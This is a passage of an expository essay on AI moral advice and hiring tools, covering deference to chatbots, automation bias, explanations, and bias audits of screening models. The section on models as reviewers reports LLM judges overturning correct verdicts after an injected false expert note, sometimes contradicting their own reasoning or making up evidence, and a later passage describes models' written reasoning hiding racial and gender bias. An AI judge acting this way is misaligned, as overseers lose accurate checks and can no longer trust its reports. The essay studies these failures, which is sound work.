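People are inconsistent too, but a model biased towards answering "no" has the same bias for every recruiter who asks it. Later models may no longer have these biases, and an employer can easily check by asking each question in both forms and comparing the answers.

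### What would show moral expertise?

A model with poor moral judgement could pass any one of these tests. It could get high ratings from readers by writing charmingly, or match the labels by always repeating majority opinion, even where the majority was prejudiced. It could do well on rubrics by giving long lists of considerations, and it would be perfectly consistent if it recommended pulling the lever in every trolley problem.

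Outsiders can judge a doctor by whether patients recover, but they can check moral advice only against other people's moral judgements, and specialists disagree. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from one ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes its output as only an approximation of what that ethicist would advise. Similarly, matching the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah would show that GPT-4 has moral expertise only if his advice is sound. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that talk of artificial moral experts assumes that moral expertise is possible, an assumption it says philosophers still need to examine.

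If there are no moral experts, the recruiter isn't one either, so the fair comparison is between the model and whoever would otherwise decide. She may have no training in ethics and only twenty minutes to read forty résumés. There is fairly good evidence that models can reliably list the relevant considerations, which could remind her of one she had missed. The evidence for letting a model decide how much each consideration should count is much weaker.

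### Models as reviewers

A company that uses an LLM judge to check another model needs the judge to keep a correct verdict even when something in its instructions suggests the opposite. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge received a record of an AI agent's attempt at a task, such as moving a database, and tools to check the result, then had to say whether the agent had succeeded. Automatic tests determined the right answer.

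Each judge assessed every task three times, and the team took the majority verdict. They then repeated the assessments with one added sentence that contradicted this verdict, stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it failed, or that it succeeded. The false note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the type of task. All four judges changed their verdicts on some tasks of every type. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the work.

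In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges reached the right conclusion in their written working but then followed the note in their final verdict. They also reversed slightly more often when they investigated for longer, though this may be because the hardest tasks took the most steps. The smaller judges more often stopped early or made up evidence.

Telling the judges that a fault existed influenced them much more than asking them to check for it, and "definitely" influenced them more than "might". A note from an expert had more influence than one from another LLM judge. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five task types, the judges were easier to push into failing good work than into passing bad work.

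These were factual questions, and the judges could check the answers. Tasks with decisive tests seemed to produce fewer reversals, and value judgements have no such test. An LLM reviewing a ranked list for bias might well be swayed at least as easily by a note saying that the personnel department has already found the list fair, but Brown and colleagues didn't test that.

There is also evidence that LLM judges have other biases, which apply more directly to value judgements. The order in which answers appear affects their judgements, and they favour longer or more polished answers and their own model's output. They give the most credit to text labelled as an expert's, less to text labelled as an ordinary person's, and the least to text labelled as an LLM's. They also give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. This resembles the human raters' dislike of disclaimers, so replacing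 the raters with an LLM judge would not remove that bias.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Notes that contradicted a wrong verdict were true, and they sometimes led the judge to correct itself. The table shows how often each kind of note changed the verdict.

| Remedy | False note overturned a correct verdict | True note corrected a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
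| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each point | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The single instruction worked best against false notes, but it also blocked more than half of the useful corrections. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the judge is right when its verdict differs from the note. Suppose they differ in 100 cases and the judge is right in 80. Without the instruction, the judge loses about 14 correct verdicts and gains 6. With it, the judge loses 4 and gains about 2. If the judge is right in only 40 cases, the notes do more good than harm, and the instruction cuts the net gain from about 11 correct verdicts to about 5. The instruction helps when the judge is right in more than about 58 of the 100 cases. A company whose notes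 come from a hasty first screening should therefore tell the judge not to defer to them, while one whose notes come from careful human reviewers may do better without the instruction.

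## Should people defer to a machine on moral questions?

Suppose the recruiter asks a chatbot whether the gap in Ben's employment should count against him, and it answers that it shouldn't. The chatbot might point out that she wouldn't mark anyone down for parental leave, and she might see for herself that nursing a dying parent is similar. In that case she is convinced by a reason, which would be just as good if it came from a stranger. Or she might agree because the chatbot usually seems sensible. This is moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it.

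People defer all the time on non-moral subjects. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give the example of a physicist who tells us that there are more than four phases of matter. We reasonably believe the physicist without checking. Landes and colleagues count someone as deferring when the adviser's word carries considerable weight, even if reasons also contribute to the change of mind.

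If an experiment records only whether people changed their answers, we can't tell whether they deferred to the advice or were persuaded by it. More recent experiments have therefore varied who seems to give the advice and whether it includes reasons.

### How far moral advice moves people

In Landes and colleagues' first study, 189 people in Britain read six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Some participants read advice to take the selfish option, and others read advice to take the unselfish one. The team told some people that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosophy PhD. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale.

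People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish under one label and 15 under the other. The study was too small to show that the labels work equally well, since the difference between them could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other. But larger experiments also suggest that the label makes little difference. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that the chatbot's contradictory answers about sacrificing one person to save five moved people's judgements in both directions. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, the advice reversed the majority view. It moved people slightly less when they knew it came from ChatGPT, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Wolff's dissertation, which includes four studies, also found no meaningful difference in persuasion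 between AI and human advisers.

Most people did not notice the influence. In the ChatGPT experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the answers they claimed they would have given still depended on which advice they had read. These results come from the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later correctly identify the adviser and the advice. People who forget advice may be less influenced by it.

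People are much warier of AI advisers when asked about them directly. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people read recommendations on dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group of people in hiding. The wording was the same whether the adviser was described as a human or an AI, but people trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it again, and put more blame on anyone who followed its advice. Even people who agreed with the AI expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human.

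Landes and colleagues found the same split within a single experiment. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but his advice was no more persuasive. People may think about machines in general when they rate an adviser, but only about the answer itself when they have just read one.

The second study by Landes and colleagues tested whether people follow an adviser less after it has given them bad advice. The 490 participants answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI questions of their own. For some of them, hidden instructions made it give useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't pulling their weight, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version at −33 and a sensible version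 at 38.

AdviceAI then gave everyone reasonable-sounding advice on the dilemma they had answered at the start. People moved towards the advice to a similar degree whichever version they had used. The rating of the useless version rose to about 1 after this one reasonable answer. Answers shifted by 18.5 points on average, but this average includes shifts in either direction, and no group answered twice without advice, so some of the change may be ordinary variation in people's answers.

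### With and without reasons

If people were weighing the chatbot's reasons, good reasons should persuade them more than none. Landes and colleagues tested this in a third study with 663 people, using only the selfish advice. One group read the recommendation with good reasons, another with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, similar in length, and a third with absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and that mythical squirrels favour a higher price.

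A recommendation without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish. Adding good reasons did not have a significantly larger effect, though the reported averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards the unselfish option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. They conclude that people follow a rule of thumb, accepting advice that "seems good enough" unless something in it is obviously wrong.

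Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found a similar result with a very different problem. They showed 1,269 people the footbridge dilemma with advice for or against pushing the man, and half of the versions gave no argument for the advice. The table shows the share of people who then judged it right to push him.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
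|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The argument made no significant difference for either source. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma burdensome and that any advice offers an easy way out. This would explain why the human adviser was about as influential as ChatGPT, and would make chatbots a concern mainly because they are always available. The published version, *Justification optional*, is more cautious, saying only that advice might offer such a way out.

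These experiments show that written reasons add little to a recommendation, but not that people ignore reasons. People already know that an extra $100 is worth having and that five lives are more than one, so a recommendation to sell the laptop online may have made them give more weight to a consideration they had thought of themselves. A better test would use a reason that few people would think of unaided, such as a fact about how employment gaps affect carers. The third study might also have been too small to detect a real but modest advantage for good reasons.

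Still, some deference is the simplest explanation, though the advice wasn't reliable enough to deserve it. The chatbot that recommended interpretive dance was about as persuasive as the sensible one. ChatGPT's answers on the footbridge dilemma contradicted each other, so they can't all have been right, but people followed answers on both sides.

### The argument from reliability

Defenders of moral advice from machines can accept all this and reply that people should still defer, but to better advisers. They argue that people should follow the more reliable judge, and that machines are, or will become, more reliable than people on moral questions, so people should follow machines.

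Landes and colleagues cite Eric Dietrich's 2001 work for the radical proposal that machines take over moral decision-making completely. A more modest proposal is the artificial moral adviser, an AI system that helps people make ethical decisions. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed one in 2018, modelled on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge whose verdicts are dispassionate, consistent and free of human bias. Myers and Everett explain the appeal of such an adviser, which would be available to many people at any hour, could predict the results of an action better than a person could, and would not favour friends.

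The argument for deferring to a machine has moral force because a bad judgement often harms someone other than the person who makes it. If a recruiter insists on her own view of forty applicants when she knows a better one is available, the applicants bear the consequences. Many people would find it strange to take their moral opinions from a machine, but they would also find it strange to let an applicant lose an interview so that a recruiter could exercise her conscience.

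But people should not always defer to a judge, even one that is clearly more reliable than they are. Suppose a model decides correctly on 90 applicants in 100 and the recruiter on 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 applicants, and the model will be right about 18 of them. If she knows nothing else, she should follow the model every time. But she may have specific evidence about some applicants, such as why Ben was out of work. If she overrules the model for eight such applicants and is right about five of them, 92 of the 100 decisions will be right, more than either would get right alone.

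The averages therefore support following the model only when the recruiter has no good reason to think this case is an exception. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a loan officer who considers an applicant creditworthy but isn't confident about it. The scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system was trained on too few people who, like this applicant, have irregular income from gig work, but follows it anyway because it usually does well. The officer is biased despite the system's good record, because the gap in the training data is a reason to trust the system less in this case.

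It is harder to show that machines are, or will be, more reliable on moral questions, because current models' ability to weigh competing considerations is largely untested. Progress in other abilities doesn't show that they are. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, draw on the orthogonality thesis, the claim from AI ethics that an artificial agent can become more intelligent without becoming more moral. A model that writes better software each year may get no better at deciding whom a company should interview.

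### Measuring moral reliability

The argument also needs a way to tell which judge is more reliable, which is difficult. For example, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* interprets the change in trolley answers between OpenAI's models as a shift towards utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. A utilitarian would call this progress, but someone who thinks people have rights that can't be overridden to benefit a greater number would say the newer model had got worse. No test of reliability can settle this disagreement without first assuming that one side is right.

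Public trust is a poor substitute for testing a moral adviser. Myers and Everett asked 377 people about four advisers, each of whom judged three versions of a dilemma in which an armed man will blow up a building unless an employee kills a colleague. One adviser always rejected the killing. Another rejected it when it would save five people but accepted it when it would save a thousand. Participants agreed with these two about equally, but trusted the first more. Nearly half thought the adviser who always accepted the killing was the most likely to be an AI. A company that chose the most trusted moral adviser might end up with the most rigid one.

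Defenders can reply that measuring reliability does not require a complete moral theory. Some judgements are clear enough to serve as tests, and we can rule out an adviser that fails them. A developer could also compare a model with a person's own better judgement. Suppose the recruiter ranks applicants in twenty minutes on a Friday, then ranks them again over two days with all the facts. If the model predicts her careful ranking better than her hurried one does, she has a reason to follow it when she is rushed, and that reason does not depend on a moral theory she rejects.

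This reply works best for mistakes she would recognise herself, such as inconsistency or errors made when tired or rushed. It doesn't help if her careful judgement is prejudiced. It also doesn't help much with the hardest cases, because a model that does well on clear cases may not do well on those where thoughtful people disagree.

Disagreement about values is a separate difficulty. Two recruiters may accept the same facts and still differ about how much loyalty to family should count against experience. Neither is necessarily mistaken, so there is no error for a more reliable judge to correct. If both defer to the same chatbot, whatever priorities it acquired in training settle their disagreement. Giubilini and Savulescu propose personalising the adviser to work from each user's own values, so its advice would differ between users.

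However, an adviser that starts from the user's values can't easily tell her that those values are wrong. Myers and Everett note that part of the theoretical appeal of an artificial moral adviser is that it offers impartial advice and does more than repeat what users already think. Developers would have to trade off personalisation against impartiality. A personalised adviser could still point out that the user treats similar applicants differently or has overlooked a fact. That may be the most useful thing it can do, and she can check such advice herself without deferring.

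### Understanding and character

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring on moral questions, even to a reliable adviser. Landes and colleagues survey their reasons. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a best friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so, but it isn't odd to believe a chemist about the boiling point of ethanol. Alison Hills connects this oddness with moral understanding, which a person develops by engaging with reasons and can't get from a verdict alone.

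Understanding also has practical uses. If the recruiter understands why she shouldn't mark Ben down for his gap, she can work out what to do about the next applicant, whose gap has a different cause. If she knows only that the chatbot said Ben's gap didn't matter, she must ask again each time and is less likely to notice a poor answer.

A defender might reply that this makes understanding valuable to the recruiter without showing that Ben should care about it. He would presumably prefer a fair decision from someone who can't explain it to an unfair one from someone who can. This reply seems right for a single decision when the advice is known to be good. It is less persuasive for a recruiter who makes thousands of decisions with advice of uncertain quality, because her understanding is then one of the few checks on that advice.

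Other objections concern character. Landes and colleagues cite Robert Howell and Roger Crisp for the view that moral deference is unvirtuous, and Howell and Shannon Brick for the view that it is inauthentic. On this account, a kind person is moved by someone's need, and a person who helps only because an adviser recommends it lacks something even if the help is the same. Iskra Fileva instead objects that people who defer don't make their own contribution to the moral life of their community.

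These objections seem strongest against habitual deference. Someone who knows she is jealous of a colleague shows good character if she asks a fair-minded friend whether the colleague deserves a promotion, rather than trusting her own judgement. Advice can also start someone's own thinking. As Landes and colleagues point out, people read ethics books and listen to sermons, and nobody considers that inauthentic.

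Landes and colleagues also argue that deferring to language models is particularly inappropriate because they produce likely text without any commitment to truth, though the reasons they give can still be good ones if the reader judges them so. The point about reasons seems right, but the lack of commitment is not decisive by itself. People rely on thermometers, which have no commitment to truth either, because they can compare one thermometer with others. Moral advice has no comparable check, which is the stronger reason not to defer.

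### Acting against one's own judgement

Sometimes a person checks the evidence, disagrees with the machine, and still defers to it, treating it as having more authority. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as negligence, the person never looks at the contrary evidence.

Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's help. In 67 of 560 estimates, the specialists adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite the cooperation game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who had judged their partner very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated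 without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI encouraged them to.

Neither experiment involved a moral question, and a sceptic might say that some participants were sensibly unsure of themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what a system's performance warrants, however confident the user is. This definition works for tumour cells, which a laboratory can count, but applying it to moral advice again raises the problem of measuring reliability.

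They argue that this kind of deference interferes with a person's autonomy. A radiologist who believes a nodule looks dangerous, but discharges the patient because the system calls it benign, acts against his own belief. They concede that the argument doesn't cover everyone, since a radiologist who sincerely believes the system is usually the better judge may be acting consistently. But they reply that an autonomous person must be able to revise that belief, and that someone whose trust never falls despite the system's repeated errors may have lost this ability. They don't say how many errors it takes, but the participants who got useless answers from AdviceAI come close to this description, because they lowered their ratings of the chatbot and were still about as willing to move towards its advice.

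Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that people have a duty to exercise judgement when a decision could gravely affect someone's life or wellbeing. They draw on the debate about autonomous weapons, in which critics say that a human must decide because a machine can't recognise the worth of the people it kills. A reviewer meets this duty by giving reasons for the decision that concern the case itself. If she ignores evidence in Ben's favour and explains that the software is usually right, she has given a reason to trust the software but no reason why Ben should lose the interview. Jovchevski and colleagues also suggest that an error made this way is more troubling than the same error by a machine that had been openly given the decision.

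Some readers will find that last claim hard to accept. If the reviewer's own judgement is worse on average, insisting that she use it means more wrong decisions, and the people harmed gain little from the fact that a human made them. The claim is more plausible where an organisation has promised a human decision, because applicants may reasonably rely on that promise and a reviewer who only passes on the machine's view misleads them. Jovchevski and colleagues also allow her to follow the system's recommendation in the end, provided that she treats it as something she could reject. They accept that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task that people can't verify.

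### Losing the ability to correct mistakes

A person who defers on one question can still notice a mistake on the next, but a profession that defers for ten years may lose that ability. Both Landes and colleagues and Jovchevski and colleagues warn of deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise. New recruiters might never acquire the ability at all. These experiments did not track moral judgement over years, so for now this is a reasonable worry supported by evidence from other skills. The shifts that Landes and colleagues measured may fade quickly. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which AI advisers gave recommendations to military cadets, proposes studying whether people who receive repeated advice eventually adopt the adviser's outlook.

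Workplace rules can speed up the loss. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that an organisation may require staff to write a detailed justification when they depart from a system's recommendation but not when they accept it. They also describe physicians who fear that software will flag them as overprescribing if they go against its advice, and that they could then damage their reputation or lose their licence. These people may defer to a system they don't trust. An employer with such a rule would see few disagreements and could mistake this for evidence that the system was right.

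When many people defer to the same model, its mistakes also become harder to find because everyone makes the same ones. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises the possibility that a model could absorb its users' moral leanings and strengthen them by repeating them as advice. Later models would then learn from people whose views the earlier ones had shaped. Accepted moral opinion has often been wrong, including about slavery and the rights of women, and it changed partly because some people refused to go along with it. A model that reliably matched majority opinion at the time would have advised against their views.

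Defenders can answer that machines might help with this too, by presenting neglected arguments and pointing out inconsistencies in accepted views. They might add that people already defer heavily to parents, clergy and newspapers, and that moral opinion changes anyway. Both points are fair, but parents and newspapers disagree with one another, so people who defer to them still meet competing views. Models from a few suppliers would offer less variety. Presenting arguments also helps only if readers weigh them, and the laptop and footbridge experiments suggest that people often don't. If moral advice can be tested only against human judgement, as seems true at present, people who rely on a machine's advice need others who form their views without it.

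## What can a reviewer see of an opaque system?

A recruiter who assesses Ben before she sees the model's assessment can tell whether the two differ. To judge which is right, she also needs to know why the model marked him down, and often she can't find out. The supplier may keep the model's workings secret, she may lack the training to understand them, or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand. People call a system "opaque" in all three cases, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

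### Secrecy, expertise and unreadable models

Suppliers usually keep their models secret to protect their products. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, has informed American judges' parole decisions, and a 2016 report found that it reproduced racial bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether a chart of a model's bias would help people make fairer parole decisions. They had no access to the COMPAS model, so they generated the charts with random numbers.

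Outsiders can partly get around secrecy by submitting inputs and comparing the outputs. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) notes that this kind of audit requires no knowledge of a system's design. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021) describes an audit of five commercial programs for labelling photographs. Three became worse at inferring a person's gender when the researchers added a background to the portrait.

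Publishing the model would not help a recruiter who can't interpret it. Training and better design can help, within limits. The people who tried Daish and colleagues' chart understood how biased the model was overall but struggled with a pop-up describing the practical consequences, so the team added an introductory video. But Romeo and Conti warn that overly simple explanations, like overly technical ones, can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among inexperienced staff who know little about AI.

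Large language models are harder to inspect. They contain billions of numbers, and no single one stands for "employment gap", so even an engineer with the complete model can't simply read off why Ben ranked below Anna. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that patients may trust a diagnosis more because they wrongly assume the doctor can explain it.

Specialists can recover some of what is inside an opaque model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) fed models texts about people of different races and genders and averaged the models' internal numbers for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gave a direction inside the model that tracked race or gender. When the model then read a résumé, they moved its internal numbers to the midpoint along that direction. This usually cut the difference in interview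 rates between groups to under one percentage point. But the method requires full access to the model, and the researchers had to know which attribute to look for.

### What the recruiter sees

Suppose the hiring tool gives the recruiter a ranking, a score for each applicant, a chart of the factors that counted for or against them, and a written reason. The ranking alone does not show what caused it. Ben may be ranked below Anna because of his employment gap, his database skills or his name.

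A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Many models are poorly calibrated. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that their text classifier made accurate predictions but gave poorly calibrated confidence scores. They had to correct the scores, which they could do because they knew the right answers. There are no known right answers for whether Ben deserves an interview, so a high score may mean only that he resembles applicants whom somebody once labelled suitable.

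If a model multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight and adds up the results, a chart of those products shows the actual calculation. For complex models, developers often use a method such as LIME, which alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The chart then describes the simple model, which may not match the complex one. Even an exact chart shows only which inputs mattered. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see their model's preference for men because gender was one of its inputs, but a preference that works through a college or a hobby is harder to spot.

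Of the things a reviewer can see, a model's written reasoning is most like the explanation a colleague would give, but it is an incomplete guide to what caused the output.

### When explanations help

Researchers long hoped that explanations would show people when to distrust a machine. Early studies seemed to support this, because people who saw explanations did better than people working alone. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that in those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations may only have persuaded people to agree with the AI more often.

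Bansal and colleagues therefore tested 1,626 people on tasks where the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the influential words in a review or gave a short argument for the answer to a logic question.

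On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and the two together 89%. Adding explanations gave 88%, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. They tended to help when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. This happened on the logic questions even with higher-quality explanations, for which a member of the team wrote an argument supporting every option, including the wrong ones. A recruiter could similarly read a reasonable argument for ranking Ben above Anna and another for ranking him below her.

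Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make the AI's answers easy enough to check. In five experiments, 731 people chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

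On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-reliance, because following the route until it hit a wall was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that took less effort to check reduced over-reliance more, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced it. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that earlier studies found no gain from explanations because checking them took about as much work as doing the task.

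The form of an explanation also matters. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants thought aloud as they worked. Explanations that used examples led to better decisions than charts of influential features, partly because the examples gave clearer signs that a prediction was unreliable. The charts disrupted participants' intuitions about the answer.

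Even when a system's answers are easy to check, people can get used to relying on them and miss errors. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, these people were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

The maze experiments suggest that a hiring tool could usefully highlight the line in a résumé that supports each fact it cites. But the recruiter has nothing like a maze's walls to check whether the model has given Ben's employment gap too much weight. A chart may show her at a glance that the gap lowered his score by eight points, but that doesn't help her judge whether the deduction is fair. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which concerns fact-checking, separates remedies that get people to consider the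 evidence themselves from remedies that help them understand the system. The chart belongs to the second group, so it is a poor substitute for Ben's account of why he stopped working.

### Explanations of a biased model

An explanation can also make a reviewer less fair. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 people predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The team trained the models to be biased, so that in each set of ten applicants the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. One version used gender directly. The other used the applicant's university, and attending a women's college counted against the applicant.

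Some participants saw a chart of how much each factor contributed to the prediction. The chart helped them recognise that the model was unfair in the version that used gender, but not in the version that used universities. In both cases, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than people who didn't. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart may have helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions.

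The chart also made participants more accurate, but the team had built the bias into the data, so women in the dataset were more likely to repay late. A lender that judged the explanations by accuracy alone would have counted them as a success.

The team then told participants that the model had failed the 80% rule, under which the acceptance rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the advantaged group. Some also learned which universities had mostly female students. Neither disclosure made decisions significantly fairer without the chart. Among participants who saw the chart, those who had also learned about the universities accepted more women, and their decisions became more equal. They had just read that decision makers should follow the 80% rule, so some may only have been complying. Still, the useful information was about the model's overall record, which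 nobody could have worked out from one applicant's chart.

Daish and colleagues put a chart of the model's overall bias beside each parole decision. Their 48 participants decided alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus the chart. The average gap in participants' accuracy between Black and white candidates was 27 points when they decided alone, 17 with the AI, and 11 with the chart. The team concludes that fairness explanations reduced bias.

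The unequal numbers of decisions are a simpler explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and the fewer decisions a person makes, the more their accuracy on two groups differs by luck. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time, as these participants were, would show average accuracy gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Chance alone would therefore produce nearly the same pattern, although the team had run a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter. The recommendations were also balanced between groups by design, so the chart could not have helped anyone spot biased advice.

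### A gap that no single list shows

Reviewers need information about a model's overall record because a model can be seriously biased even when each of its decisions looks reasonable. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of applicants from one group and 24% from a second, equally qualified group. For every 1,000 applicants from the second group, it shortlists 60 fewer than it would at the first group's rate.

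A recruiter would struggle to see the pattern in a single list. If a list has 20 applicants from each group, the tool will on average shortlist six from the first group and about five from the second. In roughly four lists out of ten, it will by chance shortlist at least as many from the second group as from the first.

An auditor can calculate how many applicants it takes to detect the gap reliably. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when the groups are treated alike (the significance level) and detect a real gap of the expected size 80% of the time (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates, the number needed from each group is approximately:

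n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.30 and 0.24, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3924 / 0.0036, or about 855, so the auditor should plan for about 860 applicants from each group. That makes 1,720 applicants in total, or 43 lists of forty. Detecting a gap of three points instead of six would require about four times as many applicants, because the formula squares the gap.

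This gap would also pass the 80% rule, since 24 is exactly 80% of 30. If the auditor doesn't know that the groups are equally qualified, a statistically significant gap is a reason to find out why the rates differ, but it doesn't show that the tool discriminates.

Rejected applicants are in a worse position than the recruiter, because each sees only one decision. Lawsuits can pool their cases. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to most of the largest American companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

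### Changing only the name

Paired testing controls for differences in qualifications. The tester writes two applications that differ only in the protected attribute, usually indicated by the name, and compares the decisions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* cites the best-known experiment on human employers, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African American names.

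Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. Most pairs received the same answer twice, so they revealed nothing about race. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 1,396 pairs received different answers. Only the applicant with the white-sounding name got a "yes" in 953 of them, and only the applicant with the Black-sounding name did in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs.

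McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be due to chance. It takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts one, squares the result and divides by the total number of split pairs. Here that gives 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most later models favoured women. Only one model dates from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is weak. But a recruiter who has read about older systems may be watching for bias in the wrong direction. The biased recommendations in the American résumé experiment, for example, imitated models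 that favoured white men.

Testing with pairs also requires fewer cases. Suppose a tool gives the two members of a pair different answers in 10 of every 100 pairs, and favours one group in eight of those 10. The gap is again six points, but a little over 200 pairs are enough to detect it with the same significance and power, instead of 1,720 separate applicants.

### What paired tests miss

A model can pass a paired test and still discriminate in use. Karvonen and Marks found that several models showed little bias in simple tests when their instructions warned against it. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave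 neutral-sounding justifications and did not reveal the bias.

The wording of a job advertisement may also affect a model's assessments. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that models favoured women in several studies, but that in another, ChatGPT's assessments reproduced the masculine language of advertisements in male-dominated fields. An employer therefore learns most by testing the tool with its own advertisements and instructions.

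Changing only the name also leaves proxies in place. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models inferred race from these affiliations and became biased. A college can also suggest prestige, so this comparison is less clean than one between names. But the bias shrank when the team neutralised the direction inside the models that tracked race, which is stronger evidence that race was responsible.

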